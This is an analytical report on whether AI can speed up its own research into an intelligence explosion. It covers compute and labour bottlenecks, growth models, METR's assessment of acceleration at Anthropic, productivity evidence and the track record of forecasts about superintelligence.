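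This doesn't hold when one of the measures has a maximum. An AI that fails once in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. If the number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, reliability only reaches 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the original equations gave an infinity that physicists later removed by changing coordinates. The same is true of the "time horizon" used by the organisation METR, which measures AI by how long its tasks would take a person. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Efficiency could also become infinite without giving an AI good judgement in fields where a computer can't check the answers.

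Growth may also end well short of the highest possible intelligence. Ord lists several limits it could reach first, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and gaps in the training data. The first AI might also have flaws that it can't overcome. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at very different levels.

Early measurements can't show which path an AI is on, because returns can strengthen or weaken at later stages. If ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would reach about 310 times its starting level after a year but would never become infinite. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the later training on checkable answers.

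## Limits from computing power, data and tasks AI cannot yet do

The basic growth equation has one input, research labour, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers would bring unlimited progress. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on, and people for the tasks AI can't yet do. If any of these stays scarce, it could hold progress back even if r is above 1.

### A thousand times more researchers on the same chips

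Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a week. AI then gives it the equivalent of a million researchers, but no more chips for experiments. The company can still run only 1,000 experiments of the same size each week, or one for every thousand researchers.

If the extra researchers can choose better experiments, learn as much from smaller ones and stop failures early, their labour can replace computing power, making the two what economists call substitutes. But if every idea needs a full-size test before anyone can build on it, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips. Labour and computing power are then complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other.

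The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. A standard formula is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and F is the research effort they produce together. All three start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = √(KL). The table keeps K at 1 and increases only L.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
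| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is below 1, adding researchers can speed up AI progress only to a limit. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that if economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital in other industries applied to AI research, they would imply a limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which implies a limit of five or six times today's pace.

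Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, not a thousandfold. They also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers were more optimistic about the effect of better colleagues. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best one rather than its median one. Davidson considers it implausible that the speed-up is capped below tenfold, and puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

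That range comes from judgement and conversations with AI researchers, not from measurement. Within it, 100,000 times the labour would raise research effort to about 20 times today's level at σ = 0.83, but 316 times at σ = 1. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that better software alone could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

Scarce chips can also stop progress from accelerating, even if they impose no ceiling on it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the case where σ = 1 and computing power makes up two-thirds of the research budget. Doubling labour alone then increases research effort by only 26%. This cuts the returns to research effort to a third, bringing their estimates of r below 1.

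### Evidence from companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They combined estimates of headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for research.

Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips. When chips get cheaper relative to wages, a company should use more computing power per employee, and the size of that shift reveals σ:

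ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest training runs, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

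The same spending can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. It has responded strongly to the lower price, so σ is 2. Now suppose its largest training runs have also grown 100-fold. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much, because it uses 100 times the computing power at a tenth of the price. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher cost, so σ is 0.

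Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which largely determines the second estimate in advance. The true ratio may be very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs and 90% on experiments. A different ratio would matter only if it had changed over time, but it could have changed a great deal since 2014.

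The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, with a different calculation of computing costs. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation also made more difference than it should have if raw computing power were the right measure.

### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

If small experiments are enough, better software reduces the limits imposed by scarce chips. An algorithm twice as efficient lets a company train twice as many models of a given ability on the same hardware. The company can then add researchers and run more experiments, which removes much of the bottleneck.

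But suppose that a useful experiment must take 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. A company that spends as much computing power on research as on that run can do 100 such experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train a better model on the same chips, but a useful experiment for that model still takes 1% of the run's computing power. As Chan and colleagues note, the efficiency gain helps research and training equally, so the number of experiments stays at 100. To escape this limit, researchers would have to learn from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a full run.

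Davidson argues that the past decade counts against such a strict limit. Training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that progress doesn't simply follow the worldwide number of large experiments, but weaker evidence about any one company, since the leading developers may have acquired chips fast enough to keep up with their own training runs.

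Other evidence suggests that scale does matter. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research from a University of Chicago group that found, roughly, that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that better training algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest ones.

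Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because companies were building ever larger models. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods there are. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, but Chan and colleagues say there is too little evidence to tell whether this will be enough.

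Ho and Whitfill propose two kinds of experiment to test how much AI research depends on computing power. One would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. The other would test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. This second kind is expensive because it requires training a model at the scale of the most advanced ones.

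Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and computing power, using AI agents in place of extra staff to save money. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected little from extra researchers alone but a lot from both together, that would suggest labour and computing power are complements. Managers have never worked with a thousand times as many researchers, though, so their answers would be most useful about the early stages.

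A company can also devote more of its existing chips to research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. In ten interviews, the researchers brought up a trade-off between using scarce computing power for a company's own research and selling it to customers. One thought that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. A company that stopped serving customers could give its research a large boost, but only once, and it would lose the income that pays for new chips.

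### When people still do a tenth of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI becomes able to do 90 days' worth of it instantly while people still need ten days for the rest. The project then goes ten times faster. Better AI can't speed it up further unless it takes over some of the remaining work. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − *a*).

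| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI is instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the limit from ten to 100, so the last few tasks matter far more than their share of the work suggests. The table also shows that automating more tasks does little if the AI is slow. With an AI ten times as fast as people, going from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the result.

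A company could also move its staff to the tasks AI cannot do. If 100 people were spread evenly over all the tasks and AI took over 90% of them, all 100 could work on the remaining 10%. Each of those tasks would get ten times as many people, which again gives a tenfold limit if the project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. The limit is higher if the company can redesign projects to need less of the slow work, and lower if extra people get in each other's way.

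### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this arithmetic into a model of self-improvement. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much output AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. The usual growth equation combines them into one number, so in that equation enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

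In the model, software quality A grows as in the earlier equation, but research effort comes from both people and AI. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. With fixed numbers of people and chips, growth keeps accelerating only if

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how well one research task can substitute for another. A higher σ makes the second condition easier to meet, because a project can more easily work around its slow tasks.

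An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency does, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once and then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability does, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. The slower kind of improvement eventually limits overall progress. In Tadepalli's model, some work is always left to humans, but an explosion can still happen if that share keeps shrinking fast enough.

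Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate how fast the human share of the work shrinks. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From this and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people did 10% of the work at first, they would do 4% after one doubling, 1.6% after two and 0.7% after three. The limit in the 90/10 example would rise from 10 to about 25, 61 and 152.

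Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for only 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. With chips fixed, that length would therefore double about every 285 days. Even so, capability appears to improve fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency ratio is barely above 1 because AI software has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold.

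Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for those quantities.

The efficiency estimate is the most uncertain part. It combines four measurements, ranging from growth of about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale. If that were the right figure for a company with a fixed number of chips, the efficiency ratio would be about 0.1 and progress would slow. But that figure measures the computing power needed to train models, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing power needed to run them.

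The capability estimate also calls for caution because it comes from 96 tasks and assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. But choosing a research direction may take an expert five minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for a possible shortage.

### The strength of the whole loop

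*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, avoids having to estimate the share of tasks AI can do. It represents AI research as a network in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Each link has a strength: the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the strengths around the loop gives the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any more people or chips:

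return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. The remaining factor must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is why they require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make research 15% more productive.

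Their estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones did. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

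A shortage of people, chips or data would weaken one of the links in the loop, so the loop could sustain itself for a while and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half only doubles efficiency. They also describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are only weak evidence of where AI labour might stop replacing people.

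Tadepalli's model can use historical data because it makes detailed assumptions about research tasks. The network model needs fewer of these assumptions, but it depends on measurements that mostly only AI companies could make, such as the share of their research budget spent on running AI. Both models put the loop fairly close to the threshold, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both rely on the observation that software efficiency has grown about as fast as research inputs, which may no longer be true. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than software efficiency, the return to research could be below 1.

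### Fields with fast and slow feedback

More chips and researchers may not help much if an AI has nothing new to learn from. Developers trained language models largely on internet data, but Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there won't be enough new data to keep AI improving even at its present pace. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for an AI that is already better than they are.

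In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. The same method suits much of AI research, but often not biology. If a project needs a week of planning and three weeks of growing cells, an AI that did the planning instantly would cut the total from four weeks to three. Robots could run more experiments at once, but each batch of cells would still need three weeks, and someone would have to build the robots.

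It is unclear how much software progress depends on new data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most improvements in algorithms are really improvements in data, and another that most let models get more out of the data they have. Better filtering of web pages is probably a one-time gain. Companies can keep creating new practice problems for models, and AI could help, though this is easiest where a computer can check the answers.

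Faster AI research would therefore probably speed up progress unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow abilities to accelerate sooner than broad ones, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields. General AI could then arrive years after AI research is automated, even if that research sped up sharply.

The gap could close quickly if the accelerated research produced an algorithm that learned from much less data, or one that let a model keep learning while people used it. Cunningham and colleagues mention both possibilities. A model that needed only a few examples could learn more from each slow experiment, and progress in a narrow field could then lead to general ability. But researchers would still have to wait for those experiments to finish to know how well the model worked in biology.

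## What AI companies' records show, and how forecasts have fared

AI companies own most of the records that could show whether AI is speeding up its own development. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks on the review, ending on 29 October, and did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse the data.

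### Twice the earlier pace

METR's published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
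| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 |

Progress over the last year ran at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, so one year brought almost two years' worth. But the 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed can also move the estimate from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, and said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

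METR offered two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is only the scores catching up with the models' ability. Or other developers may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which could hide part of a real acceleration in the combined data.

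There had been simpler explanations for Anthropic's progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined a jump in scores with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026. The model might have been unusually large, in which case later ones would fall back towards the old trend, or Anthropic might have tuned it to its own tests. METR's evidence counts against the first explanation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and scores from newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

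METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its team found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that finding almost entirely on trust. METR disclosed that one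 team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### What a doubled pace says about feedback

METR's evidence is mostly about whether AI speeds up research, and much less about whether the resulting better AI speeds it up further. If the pace doubled and then stayed there, AI would have given research a large boost without starting a runaway process. METR's main estimate is a single average rate for the period since October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising. Repeating the measurement a year later would give much better evidence on that question.

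The reinvestment sum gives a rough idea of how strong the feedback might be. Suppose the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI caused 80% of the increase, and AI had contributed nothing before. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the present pace and everything else for 1.2. Each unit of progress from other sources leads to 1.67 units in total, so k is 0.4. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, k is about 0.23. Both figures are above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Naam's estimate implies and well below the 1 that an explosion requires. They would be too low if some of the gains from recent models have yet to arrive.

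Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubled pace is a bigger change than it sounds. Her argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better software. If each used to contribute one unit a year, and compute still contributes one, then doubling the total from two to four requires three units from software. Under reasonable assumptions, software progress has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
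2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as on researchers. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments follows its old trend, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra notes that this is consistent with what Anthropic's staff said in October, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement is weak support, because their answers were emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

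The second step also assumes that Anthropic did not give its researchers extra computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had every reason to, since more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains models, which is different from the compute that tests ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

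software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stayed the same, AI would have to multiply research labour by 5.3 to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If compute grew in step with labour, both would need to grow only 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

This objection matters most for a software intelligence explosion, because moving chips from customers to researchers gives only a one-time boost. But AI may be the reason the extra experiments were worth running, so how credit is split between AI and compute is partly a matter of convention.

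The uncertainty also matters in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly due to AI, as a threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. Plausible estimates range from 1.1 to 3, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the true figure is above 2.

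### Why more code is not the same as faster progress

Companies' own figures are often more dramatic than METR's. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

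Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise not have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent that long on them, so the fixes were worth less than four years of research.

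Writing code is also only part of research. If it counts for a third, meaning that output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, then eight times as much code doubles output, other things being equal. If it counts for a quarter, output rises by 68%. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) used standard economic models, all of which gave a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone. This result assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

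Code can also pass a test without being useful. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding test. Anthropic's figures avoid part of this problem because they include only code the company accepted.

Even good code may not lead to many more results. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. Naam reported that a huge increase in tokens per researcher at OpenAI came with only a modest increase in experiments.

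Staff surveys have similar problems. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thought was somewhat too high. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and added that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking employees who understand exactly what different measures of productivity mean, even if they are not a representative sample. It also says that a confirmed fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

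Anthropic's results on research tasks are better evidence of what AI can take over. In one recurring test, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, AI agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, although the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

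People chose the goal and the scoring in both cases. Anthropic tested judgement more directly by collecting 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then prompting models to propose a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is informative, but the 64% does not mean AI has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

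Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if AI never learned to choose good research directions, because people could spend all their time on the small share of work that involves choosing them. But if that share stayed at 5%, research could become at most 20 times as fast, which supports only a weaker claim than compounding progress. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

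### Evidence outside the companies

If AI were speeding up research in general, public records of discoveries might show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in three fields. Discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though these are harder to count objectively. Discoveries of faster or more efficient algorithms had not accelerated dramatically.

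Optimisations most closely resemble the improvements that would drive a software intelligence explosion, so their slow progress is some evidence against a strong feedback loop at the time. But the study covers only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reason to keep their best algorithms secret. The second finding is already out of date, because AI's results in mathematics since August have been far more striking.

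Progress in AI can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data that was not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The acceleration was caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which came from a new training method developed by human researchers. A single invention like this can raise the pace for a year or two, which makes it hard to tell a feedback loop from a series of good ideas.

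Revenue is even less reliable as a sign of feedback. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company earns 9 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 10 to 37 to 181. Its annual growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold, although neither company has sped up.

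### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues finished their interviews in September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry and from non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, the risks, and possible rules.

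Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for participants as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar progression from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves.

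They disagreed about what would happen after that point. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Technical doubts about such growth came up in 16 of the 25 interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would generate ideas easily but find it hard to tell the good ones from the bad.

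People on each side had explanations for the other's view. A researcher with company experience said insiders had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Others noted that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank. These explanations could all be true, but they don't settle who is right. The sample was small, ten participants were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, and many people who declined may have been less interested in the subject. The split is therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

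### The old dates

Most early forecasts of superhuman AI gave dates that have since passed without it. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that the singularity would come between 2005 and 2020.

Vinge's record is harder to score because his 1993 essay contained two predictions. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. That date has passed, though someone could argue that the means existed by then and nobody had yet put them together. He also wrote that he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. That period has about four years left, and the one Bostrom forecast in 1998, the first third of the twenty-first century, has about seven.

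| Forecast | Made in | Period | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1965 | by 2000 | missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | still open |
| Bostrom | 1998 | by about 2033 | still open |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2005 to 2020 | missed |

Two of the four forecasts missed, which is weak evidence about whether the open ones will come true. Yudkowsky's detailed account of how self-improvement would work did not give him an accurate date. He expected a small group with the right design to build a seed AI, but progress depended heavily on growth in data and computing power, which Vinge and Bostrom had both taken into account. Their forecasts also gave wider ranges, which made them less likely to fail.

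### Recent forecasts and their errors

Forecasts over shorter periods have mostly erred in the other direction, by expecting too little progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

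Cotra's forecasts went wrong in the same way. In January 2026, the best measured model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. By early March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and more than half of that growth had happened in roughly the first two months. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long.

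Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

These errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on tests and revenue, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence. The forecasts all covered the same 18 months or so, so one unexpectedly fast stretch could have made them all too low. Test scores can also rise much faster than the ability to do work that is hard to specify, so a forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath may still expect full automation too soon.

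*AI 2027* made more specific claims. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, algorithms improve 50% faster with AI's help by early 2026, twice as fast by late 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. AI becomes a better programmer than any person in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. Several of its authors expected these events to happen later.

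Mowshowitz considers METR's finding several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, software progress is about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before by Cotra's arithmetic, a speed the scenario doesn't reach until about January 2027. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, the same arithmetic gives only 1.6 to 1.8 times, slightly behind schedule. The scenario also counts only the part of the speed-up due to AI. Events have therefore stayed fairly close to the scenario so far, but its boldest predictions are for 2027, when the pace has to rise from about three times normal to many times that within months.

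### When full automation might come, and what would follow

Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated differ by about five years. In February 2026, Kwa published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated in about 2032. In November, Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation. Mowshowitz quotes him as projecting that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

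Part of the difference is that Todd had nine more months of evidence, and progress in those months was unusually fast. But the methods also differ. Extending a trend in automation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the earlier work, and the remaining work increasingly consists of choices about research direction that people still make themselves. If those choices are much harder to automate, the trend will slow shortly before full automation.

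Cotra argues that if the present acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year, so before the end of 2027. She calls this the naive extrapolation, and METR's single average rate can't establish that the acceleration compounds.

*AI 2027* gives an unusually precise timeline for the last stage, in which AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in late summer 2027 and superintelligence follows about four months later. Chan and colleagues project that reaching a tenfold pace would take about a year and a half, which implies a slower start. Forecasters can extend trends in test results and automation to estimate when AI will surpass the best researchers, but they have no record of how long superintelligence would take to follow. Estimates of that interval still depend on r, on how short each round of improvement can become, and on how much better at research the first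 fully automated system is than the people it replaces.

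## What remaining recognisably human could mean

"Recognisably human" has several meanings, and people in the same future could be human in one sense and not in another. Suppose engineers copy a living woman's brain processes into a computer and run them a thousand times faster than her brain does. The resulting emulation has her memories and character but no body, and it lives through about 19 years in its first week of clock time. Whether the emulation is the original woman or only resembles her is a separate question.

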